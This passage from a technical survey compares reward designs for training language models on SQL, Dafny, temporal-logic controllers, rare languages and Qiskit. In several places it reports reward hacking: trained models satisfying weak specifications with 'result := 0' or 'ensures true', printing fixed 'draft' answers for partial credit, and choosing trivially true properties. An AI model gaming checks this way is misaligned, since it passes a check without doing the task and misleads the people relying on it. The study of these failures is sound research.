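| Questions for reinforcement learning | 8,026 from BIRD | 5,000 synthetic | 27,785 from BIRD, Spider and a synthetic set |
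| 7B model, BIRD development set | 64.0% | 66.6% | 68.9% |

The scores in the last row can't be used to rank the rewards, because the systems also differ in their starting models and in the extra steps they use. For example, Reasoning-SQL first has another model pick out the relevant tables, and SQL-R1 chooses among eight queries by vote.

Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query can score higher than a correct one. But they describe the judge as grading only queries that return a wrong result. If so, a wrong query that closely resembles the reference could score almost 6 points, while a correct one written in a completely different way would score little more than 5. The claim holds if correct queries automatically receive the judge's 2 points, which is probably what they intended.

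They also provide the most direct comparison of a plain reward with a richer one. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 58.7% of BIRD's development questions correctly before training, 62.3% after training with the execution reward alone and 64.0% with all the reward terms. The additional terms gained 26 of 1,534 questions. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, repeating the same training with another seed changed the score by more than that. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning is clearer on unfamiliar data. On Spider, fine-tuning on BIRD lowered the model's score from 77.9% to 68.1%, while reinforcement learning with all the reward terms raised it to 78.7%.

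SQL-R1's reward is nearly the same as Arctic's under GRPO, although it looks more elaborate. Without the length term, a correctly formatted answer receives 6 if the result is right, 0 if the query runs but returns the wrong result, and −1 if it does not run. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so only their relative distances matter. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, SQL-R1's values are 1, 0.14 and 0, and Arctic's are 1, 0.1 and 0.

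Ma and colleagues then removed one reward term at a time. The score fell from 63.1% to 60.4% without the format term, to 60.7% without the term for queries that run, and to 62.4% without the term for correct results. The last drop doesn't show the effect of removing all reward for correctness, because the model still received the length term only when its results were correct.

Yao and colleagues also tried finer rewards but saw no significant improvement. They report that such rewards made models "lazy", settling for partial credit, but give no figures. Other choices made more difference. A better prompt raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 67.9% to 70.5%, a larger gain than *Reasoning-SQL* got from replacing the plain reward with the rich one. They also removed about 3,100 training questions, mostly because the reference query returned an empty table, which any query with an impossible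 condition would match. The finished model scored 71.8% on BIRD's hidden test set. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a Databricks model trained with execution rewards on BIRD data alone later reached 73.6%.

In *Think2SQL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model reached 50.0% with a reward that also gave credit for partly correct results, and 48.5% with the plain reward. When the model had supervised fine-tuning first, it reached 48.2% with either reward. A later version of *Think2SQL*, with newer models, reports a significant advantage for a dense reward. For Ludii, a dense reward was probably essential, because most attempts failed outright. A model that already answers more than half of BIRD's questions will much more often produce a group with both right and wrong queries, which makes the plain reward informative enough.

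### When the reference is wrong

All these rewards measure agreement with the reference query, which may be wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a much harder successor to Spider. A language model with access to the databases checked each example for errors in up to 30 rounds. Two experts independently reviewed everything it flagged, and the team then searched for similar errors in other examples.

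| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Query contradicts the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misinterprets the data or the tables | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong background knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

One reference query in Spider 2.0 swaps longitude and latitude, and one in BIRD counts kindergarten children among pupils in grades 1 to 12. The true error rates could be higher, since nobody checked all the unflagged examples as carefully. The rate for Spider 2.0 may have fallen since, because its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after releasing the version that Jin and Zhu examined.

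To see how the errors affect rankings, the team drew 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 open-source systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Others moved by up to nine places in either direction. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32. With 100 questions, a few answers can separate neighbouring systems, so the exact places mean little, but CHESS's 19-point change is too large to dismiss. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query turned a CHESS failure into a success, and in five of those the reference had lacked a `DISTINCT`.

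The damage is worse in training, because the model learns the errors. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts check about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set, in two to four rounds each, and found errors in 61.1% of them. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%. A language model alone could not have done this work, because it found only 24.5% of the errors in the examples, although 90.6% of those it reported were real.

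They then trained Kimi-K2.6 on the corrected examples and tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. Its accuracy rose by 7.2 points on one and 5.0 on the other. Training on the original BIRD data, which has 3.8 times as many examples, lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even with the improved reward. In one experiment, a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. This is reward hacking without deliberate exploitation, since the wrong query earned a higher reward.

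The improved reward added another 2.8 and 3.8 points to the model trained on corrected data. This gain is the combined effect of the VeriEQL check and the penalties for ignoring the background notes. The final model reached 93.8% on the fully corrected questions. Human experts scored 92.96% on BIRD's uncorrected test set, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

A test suite does not protect against a wrong reference and can make matters worse. Suppose the reference for the tea question lacks `DISTINCT` and the model's query has it. On database 1 both return Ana and Ben, so the correct query happens to be rewarded. If database 2 is added, the results differ there and the correct query loses its reward. It therefore makes sense to correct the references before making the comparison stricter.

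### Questions with more than one right answer

Some questions have several reasonable readings, and the reference answer reflects only one of them. One BIRD question asks which driver "has the slowest time in the 3rd lap" of the French Grand Prix. It could mean one year's race or all of them, and the answer could be a name or a number. Zhu and Choi attribute 69% of their final model's remaining errors to ambiguous questions, where the model's answer fit a valid reading other than the reference's.

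Rewarding agreement with a single reference answer teaches the model to guess what the annotator meant. Suppose a question has two valid readings, and GRPO samples eight correct queries, four for each reading. The four that match the reference get an advantage of +1, and the other four get −1. The model learns to avoid a valid reading, and its new preference may reflect only one annotator's habit.

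Sometimes it is enough to change how results are compared. For a request such as "list any two papers by this author", Zhu and Choi have the reference return all the papers and accept any two of them. If the question asks for a particular order, they compare the results row by row. Otherwise, somebody has to rewrite the question or add a note that clarifies its meaning. BIRD has such notes, but models do not always follow them. In one example, the note defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model counted every recipe with less than 5. Eight of 33 failures in a pilot study came from ignoring a note. Zhu and Choi then required the model to turn each note into a condition and check its query against that condition, with a penalty of 0.1 for skipping a step. After this change, one of 23 failures came from ignoring a note.

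A dataset could also store a reference for every valid reading of a question. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes two collections that do so. In AMBROSIA the ambiguity is in the question's wording, while in AmbiQT it comes from the database, which may have two columns that both fit the question. Rewarding a match with any of the references would avoid penalizing valid answers, but a user who meant one reading would still often get the other.

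A model can instead ask the user, particularly when the request leaves out something that no list of readings can supply. *ARCS* (2026) calls this underspecification and distinguishes it from ambiguity. BIRD-Interact tests how models handle it by removing information from complete questions and providing a simulated user who can answer the model's questions about them. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed 8.7% of the tasks in conversation and 17.0% when it could decide when to ask and when to explore the database. The same set-up could supply a training reward. If the simulated user has one fixed reading and reveals it only when asked, comparing query results with the reference answer will favour a model that asks over one that guesses.

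## Dafny and model checking: when a proof checker gives the reward

Comparing the results of two queries tests them only on the databases they are run on, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Dafny is a programming language in which each program carries a specification, a formal statement of what it must do, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Strictly speaking, Dafny is a general-purpose language and not a DSL, but its notation for specifications has a single purpose, and training text is as scarce as for many DSLs. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, searched public sources for Dafny programs and had only about 1,200 left after cleaning.

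This Dafny method returns the larger of two numbers:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method finishes. A `requires` line would add a precondition, which limits the inputs the specification covers. The verifier translates the code and the specification into logical formulas without running the method, and an automatic solver looks for integers that would break the postcondition. A program with a loop usually also needs invariants, statements that stay true on every pass, because the solver cannot follow a loop of unknown length step by step. No procedure can decide every question of this kind, so the verifier sometimes fails to verify a correct program, but it should never accept code that breaks its specification.

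The proof of `Larger` covers every pair of numbers, but it shows only that the result is at least as large as both inputs. A version that adds 997 to the larger number still verifies, even though it returns 1,000 for 2 and 3 instead of 3. Any single test would expose the error, despite covering only one pair, because a test includes the right answer. With the further postcondition `ensures m == a || m == b`, the result must also be one of the two inputs, so it can only be the larger one.

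### A full reward for returning zero

A verifier-based reward is only as good as the specifications in the training tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for given specifications, on tasks drawn from the APPS programming puzzles. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, though the reward gave some credit to programs that compiled without verifying.

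Tan then inspected outputs for five tasks. One task was about packing cowbells, but its specification only required the result to be zero or more, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`, which is wrong. In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm. The model called that function, which gives the required answer, but it learned nothing about how to calculate the area itself. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from such specifications.

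For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger set of tasks on how well each specification matched its description, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On these, the reward reached 0.247 at best and fell back to 0.097 by the end of training. A model with 30 billion parameters did better when it could make up to four attempts and see the verifier's error messages in between. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives a starting point of 9.7%, which matches the smaller model's final score.)

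### Rewarding a specification for what it rules out

Yan and colleagues reversed the task by giving the model a finished program and having it write the specification and the invariants. This is slow work for people; in an earlier project they cite, two computer scientists needed about 220 hours for 50 entry-level programs. When the reward depended only on verification, more of the model's specifications verified, but their quality kept falling. The model left out whatever it could not prove, and the emptiest specification, `ensures true`, verifies for almost any program.

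They therefore added a reward for specifications that are at least as strong as a reference specification, which Dafny can check by proving two implications:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \big(\mathrm{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The new specification must cover at least the same inputs as the reference and guarantee at least as much about the output. This stopped the fall in quality, though slightly fewer programs passed verification. But a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references, and a weak reference is easy to match.

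Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with examples of what the program cannot do. They prepared these examples before training, in three steps:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the program, including unusual ones such as an empty list.
2. The program runs on each input, which gives the real output.
3. The language model proposes plausible wrong outputs for the same input.

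The programs are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so none of these wrong outputs can occur. A good specification should reject all of them. If an early specification already does, a language model looks for weaknesses that the examples may have missed, and the process can repeat. This cost about $250 for 5,002 programs across three sets.

One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element. A stronger one drops the requirement and also guarantees that, for a non-empty array, the result is one of the elements.

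| Input | Real output | False output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification accepts 99 for the empty array because it does not constrain the output for inputs outside its precondition. A model therefore gains nothing by restricting a specification to easy inputs.

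The reward has four parts. An answer earns 0.05 if it contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. Only an answer that verifies can earn the remaining 0.50, in proportion to the share of false outputs that its specification rejects. If both specifications in the table verify, a verifier alone would score them equally, but this reward gives the weak one 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4, or 0.625, and the stronger one 0.875.

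Under the staged reward alone, an empty specification that verifies would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for empty conditions such as `ensures true`. They also give none if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. A nearly empty condition, such as "the result is at least −1", could presumably still earn 0.50.

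### Thirteen more programs out of 232

Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, each starting from a model that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Dafny. They compared SpecRL with that SFT model and with reinforcement learning in which the last 0.50 was all or nothing, depending on whether Dafny could prove the specification at least as strong as a reference. The main test was DafnyComp-Spec, a set of 232 programs that average 227 lines and about six methods. The three middle columns give the average share of false outputs rejected in a single attempt:

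| Parameters | SFT | Reference-based reward | SpecRL | Attempts that verify with SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.8% | 19.5% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 17.1% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 8.0% |
| 7 billion | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 10.4% |

With eight attempts per program, the largest SFT model produced a verified answer for 26 of the 232 programs, the model trained with the reference-based reward for 33, and SpecRL for 39. Huang and colleagues report the rise from 26 to 39 as a 50% improvement, which is a relative figure; SpecRL still produced no verified answer for most programs. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model without this training, produced verified answers for 53.

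The rejection scores are harder to interpret. They are higher than the share of attempts that verify, so they must include specifications that Dafny could not prove. Such a specification may be false, and one that rejected every output, including correct ones, would score 100%. This problem appeared to some extent when Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for verification. Its rejection score rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of its answers verified than before reinforcement learning.

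Better evidence comes from a measure that SpecRL did not train for. SpecRL's 7-billion-parameter model wrote a specification provably at least as strong as the reference in 5.9% of its attempts, compared with 3.0% for the model rewarded for exactly this. One case suggests why. The method `findItem` searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification guarantees only that the name is in the list if the answer is true, so a method that always returns false satisfies it. The model with the reference-based reward added that the answer must be true if the first item matches. That was enough to make its specification stronger than the reference and earn the full reward, so covering the rest of the list would not have increased the reward. Its specification rejected five of eight false outputs, while SpecRL's covered every position and rejected all eight.

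Stronger specifications can also help Dafny verify other parts of a program. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called method's specification, not its code. If the specification of `Larger` guarantees only that the result is at least as big as both inputs, Dafny can't prove in any caller that the result is one of the inputs, even though the code always returns one of them.

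SpecRL treats the program's behaviour as correct. If a programmer had reversed the comparison in `Larger`, so that it returned the smaller number, the larger number would count as a false output, and the best possible specification would describe the bug exactly.

### Ranking driving instructions with a model checker

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) had earlier used formal checking as feedback in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, with the aim of replacing human raters. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for step-by-step instructions for driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. They then asked it to rephrase the steps with a fixed vocabulary of observations, such as "car from left", and actions, such as "turn right". A parser turned the rephrased steps into a controller, a small machine that moves between states and chooses an action in each.

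The controller ran inside an equally simple model of the junction, in which lights change and cars and pedestrians come and go. The model checker NuSMV searched all combined states of the controller and the junction for violations of 15 traffic rules. Each DPO pair contained two answers to the same request, and the preferred answer was the one whose controller satisfied more rules. After training on about 3,000 pairs, the language model produced controllers that satisfied 90% of the rules, up from 60%.

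The model checker found a mistake in the right-turn task that a reader could easily miss. The original instructions were to look for cars from the left, then check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. While the car checks for pedestrians, the light can change and another car can arrive from the left. In the trained model's instructions, the car checks for cars and pedestrians in one step, and the resulting controller satisfied every rule.

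The rules themselves leave gaps, however. One of them, in temporal logic, is

$$\Box\,(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stop})$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "at some later time or now". A car that drives through the crossing and stops at the next junction satisfies it. A car that never moves satisfies this rule and the other four that the paper gives as examples, so the full set needs rules about completing the task as well. Counting rules also treats them as equally important, although hitting a pedestrian is much worse than an unnecessary stop.

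The same group later stopped changing the model's weights. *LAD-VF* (2025) turns the verifier's feedback into a written correction to the prompt. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the feedback to rewrite a reusable description of a robot skill, such as driving around an obstacle. On a ground robot and a drone, the resulting plans satisfied 97.2% of the formal requirements, after fewer than 100 examples and in about a quarter of the training time of the fine-tuning methods. One requirement, that the robot must stop in the next step if it sees a person, is stricter than its 2023 counterpart. The team also measured how often the robot completed its task, which would reveal a robot that stayed safe by standing still. But a language model writes the code that connects words such as "stop" to the robot's sensors and motors, and nobody verifies that code. If it is wrong, the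 robot may violate a requirement that its plan was proven to satisfy.

Other papers still train on preference pairs. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DPO for PDDL, a language for planning problems. A planner checks the model's answers in advance and supplies the preference labels, so training doesn't have to wait for it. *TLA-Prover* (2026) applies preference training to TLA⁺, a language for describing concurrent computer systems. Without tuning, fewer than one in ten attempts passed its model checker. The paper warns of a reward hacking risk specific to training for formal verification. A model that writes both the system and the properties to check can pass by choosing properties that are always true.

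### Comparing a specification with the request

Tan's cowbell task shows why a trainer needs to know whether a specification matches the request before rewarding a proof. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, answer part of this question by proof. Their tool can prove that a specification is strong, meaning it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, or weak, meaning it allows more than one for some input.

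To prove that a specification is strong, the tool calls the method twice with the same input and has Dafny prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the called method's specification, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows exactly one output for each input. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a modified program that also verifies and an input on which its output differs from the original's. One benchmark method should count how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the count is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

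Silva and colleagues used a tool to check 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. In one of them, VeriEquivBench, a language model had been asked to write both strong and weak specifications. Of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" in files with a single method, 252 (70.2%) were weak. The labels in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, came from people and were much more accurate. The tool's results differed from 20 of those 218 labels, and 19 of the 20 were also weak specifications labelled strong.

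Such a check would have removed the cowbell task before training. But it can also flag specifications that are loose for a good reason, since a request such as "name any customer who has bought tea" has many right answers. A specification that permits only one output can also be wrong. If the specification for `Larger` required it to return one of its inputs, and required the result to be no bigger than either input, the only permitted output would be the smaller number. Silva and colleagues found one such case among the human-labelled methods, where the specification permitted a single result that differed from the one in the task description.

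Researchers usually measure agreement with the request itself by comparing the model's specification with one written by a person. CLEVER does this in Lean, a language for proofs and programs. Each of its 161 tasks contains a description in English and a hidden reference specification. The model writes its own specification and must then prove it equivalent to the reference. This is stricter than comparing results on a few databases, because the two specifications must agree on every input.

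The proof does not help if the reference is wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents work through CLEVER and investigated the cases where the agents could not prove equivalence. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings one by one and accepted all of them. The error rate is close to what Jin and Zhu found in BIRD's reference queries, although people wrote CLEVER's references in a formal language designed for precision.

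In another 13 tasks, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. With a simple prompt, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 147 tasks but could prove only 59 equivalent to the reference. The agent decided what was defensible, and Sosso and colleagues then inspected its work. With more detailed instructions, it wrote defensible specifications for 157 tasks and proved 56 equivalent. The team then asked for every admissible reading of the 105 remaining tasks. Of the resulting 290 specifications, 15 matched a reference. A reward for equivalence would have treated most of these defensible answers as failures. It would also have accepted a contradictory specification as a match for a contradictory reference, since two statements that nothing can satisfy are logically equivalent.

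Other scores are less strict. According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA, another Lean benchmark, first tries to prove that the model's specification is neither too loose nor too narrow. This is usually inconclusive, so most scores come from tests. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a judge match each part of the English text with the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, and mark defects and passages whose meaning is unclear. This method needs no reference and can show where a condition is missing, but like Tan's filter, it depends on a judge for the verdict.

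### What remains for the user to decide

All of these methods compare one written statement with another. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalization as one that allows exactly the behaviour the user intends. No tool can check this automatically, because only the user knows what that behaviour is. A second specification written to check the first would be open to the same doubt.

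With a proof, we therefore check whether the specification describes what we wanted, instead of checking the program itself. This is often easier, because the two postconditions of `Larger` remain valid however complicated the code becomes. But mistakes in a specification can survive even in carefully verified software. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, whose specification did not require each request to take effect only once. When researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests, the faulty version still verified.

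For many DSLs, there is little difference between the two questions. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which treats translating a user's wishes into checkable statements as an open research problem, describes DSLs as notations for complete specifications from which a tool can generate correct code. In the porch-light example, a specification requiring the lamp to come on at sunset from Monday to Friday would repeat the rule almost word for word, and a proof that the two agree would not settle what should happen on a public holiday.

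Asking the user to read the specification is unreliable because, as Kaufman and colleagues found, people often miss faults in formal statements that a concrete input would expose. SpecRL and DafnyCert already generate such inputs, but neither uses them to question a user. Someone who overlooks the missing postcondition in `Larger` would immediately see that 1,000 is the wrong answer for 2 and 3.

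## Rare languages and quantum programs: rewards from running tests

An input paired with its correct output, such as the inputs 2 and 3 with the output 3, is also the simplest basis for a reward. It needs no verifier or specification, and it stays the same whether the program is in Python, Fortran or any other language that can read two numbers and print one. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this fact, designed to train models on languages with few examples and few specialists without writing new tests for each language.

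### One set of tests for many languages

Most collections of programming tasks assume one language. One MBPP task, for example, asks for a Python function that recognises non-prime numbers, and its tests are Python assertions that a Fortran compiler cannot read. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had a language model rewrite such tasks as requests for complete programs. In the rewritten version of this task, the program reads a whole number as plain text and prints `True` or `False`, and the assertions become a list of inputs and expected outputs, such as `False` for 2 and `True` for 10. Rewritten tasks must also specify details such as separators and decimal places, because a correct answer in an unexpected format would fail. This worked for 776 of MBPP's 974 tasks, but for most of their training the team used 5,369 harder problems from the contest website Codeforces, which already had this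 form.

Adding a language requires a short configuration file, which is four lines long for Lua. The file contains an instruction for the model (such as which version of the language to use), a command that installs the language, a file name, and the commands that compile and run a program. The software runs each program in an isolated container and gives a reward of 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise, including when the program times out. The team trained with GRPO, using 32 programs per problem and no KL penalty.

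With this sparse reward, Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had very little to learn from in Fortran at first. Only 158 of about 172,000 attempts (0.09%) at the training problems passed. Even if these successes had been spread evenly, only about 3% of the groups would have contained one. The team had already helped the model by having a stronger model identify misconceptions about Fortran from its faulty programs, then adding the resulting advice to the instruction. This was enough to start the training, and 6.6% of attempts passed over the whole run. The team removed the advice for the final test.

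| Contest problems solved at the first attempt (%) | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B before training | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B after training | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B before training | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 8B after training | 25 | 25 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, for comparison | 25 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Each trained score comes from a separate model trained only for that language. Results vary somewhat from run to run. Two more Lua runs with the same group size and temperature reached 19.9% and 21.6%, so the 23% in the table is at the upper end. Three models from other families also improved on most tests, but two smaller models did not, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

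Much of what the models learned was the language itself. Another language model classified the faults in Qwen 3 4B's OCaml programs before and after training. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because cruder mistakes had hidden them before. This is a larger change than Padula and Soemers thought reinforcement learning could realistically make. But Qwen's earlier training almost certainly included a good deal of Fortran and OCaml, whereas a company's private language would be new to it.

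Imitating a stronger model worked less well. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, but it solved only 3% of the test problems, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. They do not mention discarding solutions that failed the tests, so filtering those out might have improved the result.

Specialising also lowered Qwen 3 4B's score in R, from 10% to 3% after training on Lua and to 3.9% after training on Julia. These figures, reported by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that the training does not lower performance in other languages. Python scores stayed within three points, and the models from other families showed no comparable loss.

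### Languages whose programs print nothing

None of the five languages is a DSL in the strict sense, although R, a language for statistics, comes fairly close. The method needs programs that read input, print the one right answer and stop, which many DSL programs don't do. A Structured Text program repeats its scan for as long as the machine is on. A Ludii description or a porch-light rule has no output of its own, a Verilog module describes a circuit, and HTML, LaTeX and Mermaid produce something to look at. SQL is borderline because the database can serve as input and the resulting table as output, but comparing tables requires rules about row order and duplicates. A CVX problem can have several equally good solutions, and the team excluded problems with more than one right output.

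An adapter can often handle the difference, as Chen and colleagues' scan-by-scan evaluator does for Structured Text. But someone has to write an adapter for each language and decide what counts as a match, which is much of the work that *Agnostics* was meant to save.

### Qiskit: tests for programs with random results

Qiskit is IBM's open-source toolkit for quantum computers. Its programs are Python programs, but the part that describes the quantum computation works like a small language of its own. This one links two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits:

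```
qc = QuantumCircuit(2)
qc.h(0)
qc.cx(0, 1)
qc.measure_all()
```

The `h` line puts qubit 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and the `cx` line flips qubit 1 whenever qubit 0 is 1. A measurement therefore gives 00 or 11, each half the time. With `cx(1, 0)` instead, the program would flip qubit 0 only if qubit 1 were 1, but qubit 1 is always 0. The program would still run without an error, but a measurement would give 00 or 01.

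A test of the results has to run the circuit many times and allow for chance. If it required exactly 500 results of 00 in 1,000 runs, it would reject the correct program about 97% of the time. If it accepted anything from 450 to 550, it would reject it only about once in 700 tries. Real quantum computers also make errors, so a test on hardware has to allow a few results of 01 and 10.

Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant*, generated requests and matching unit tests from templates, then ran the model's programs against the tests on simulators or quantum hardware. Only about 10% of the problems needed access to IBM's service for running quantum jobs, so they computed most of the rewards on ordinary computers. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, trained it further on Qiskit code, and merged it with a version that follows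 instructions.

For DPO, they sampled 16 programs per request and randomly picked one that passed. They paired it with the most similar program that failed, measuring similarity with a model that turns each program into a list of numbers for comparison. This gave about 4,900 pairs. The two versions of the `cx` line would make an ideal pair. Everything before the first difference cancels in the DPO loss, because the model gives the same probability to the same opening in both programs. Training acts on the choice between `0, 1` and `1, 0`, and on whatever follows it. In the early Siemens rounds, by contrast, the model learned mainly grammar from the pairs.

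The GRPO reward was the share of unit tests passed (weight 1) plus a reward for the required answer format (weight 0.1). If all 32 programs in a group fail every test, GRPO's rescaling inflates this small format reward, as it did with the reward for the idle porch-light rule.

The test set, Qiskit HumanEval, has 151 problems. Its hard version leaves out the import statements, so the model has to import the right parts of Qiskit itself.

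| Training of the 14B model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-following model | 39.7% | 18.5% |
| Further training on Qiskit code, then merging | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| The same, then SFT | 44.4% | 22.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 50.3% | 26.5% |
| The same, then SFT and GRPO | 46.4% | 26.5% |
| The same, then DPO and GRPO | 45.7% | 28.5% |

SFT on working code and explanations of the underlying physics did not help. DPO alone was best on the standard problems, where adding GRPO solved seven fewer problems. DPO followed by GRPO was best on the hard problems, but only by three. Dupuis and colleagues never applied GRPO directly to the merged model, so we cannot tell from the table which method is better from the same starting point.

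With 64 attempts at each standard problem, most of the models solved about 73% of the problems, and the merged model without feedback training solved about four percentage points more. On these problems, feedback training made a correct first attempt more likely but did not expand the set of problems the model could solve.

*QSpark* (Kheiri, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Qiskit system, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, whose results also seem to favour preference pairs. It scored 56.3% with ORPO, which learns from pairs as DPO does, and 49% with GRPO. But the paper's breakdown of GRPO's results by difficulty adds up to 85 of 151 problems, which is 56.3%, the score it reports for ORPO. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence. The GRPO reward gave a weight of 0.7 to passing tests, 0.2 to shallow circuits and 0.1 to using few qubits.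 Under the formula as printed, a tiny circuit that fails every test can score nearly 0.3, more than a large one that passes 40% of them.

### Passing eight tests out of ten by ignoring the input

Dupuis and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, while Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave nothing for partial success. To see what difference this makes, take the non-prime task with ten test inputs: 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 21, which are not prime, and 2 and 7, which are. Suppose a GRPO group contains these four programs:

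| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, all or nothing | Advantage, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints True whatever the input | 8 | 0 | +1.13 |
| Prints True for even numbers above 2, otherwise False | 7 | 0 | +0.86 |
| Checks all divisors correctly but swaps True and False | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The model learns nothing from this group when the reward is all-or-nothing. When the reward is the share of tests passed, it learns most strongly to print True, even though a program that ignores its input can't be correct. The program that only needs two words swapped to be correct gets the same advantage as the one that doesn't compile.

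Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran normally but printed a wrong answer. This reward was cruder than the share of tests passed, since a program could earn it without passing any. The models began to offer "draft" answers that printed a fixed text such as 0. The two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out Codeforces problems in Lua, compared with 24.8% with the all-or-nothing reward.

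Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, point out another weakness of the share passed, which is that easy tests usually outnumber hard ones. On 53% of their training problems, over 90% of the tests were ones that Qwen3-8B already passed in more than 80% of its attempts. A program can therefore score well by passing many easy tests, without getting any closer to a full solution. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

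$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N_j}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's attempts that pass test $j$, and $N_j$ is approximately the number of tests of similar difficulty. A program earns the sum of the weights of the tests it passes, and the training adds a separate reward for passing them all.

In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of attempts pass, and ten hard tests, which 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. If the score is the share of tests passed, the first program scores 82% and the second 50%. With the new weights, each easy test is worth 0.0015 and each hard test 0.067, so the second program scores higher, at 0.41 to the first's 0.13.

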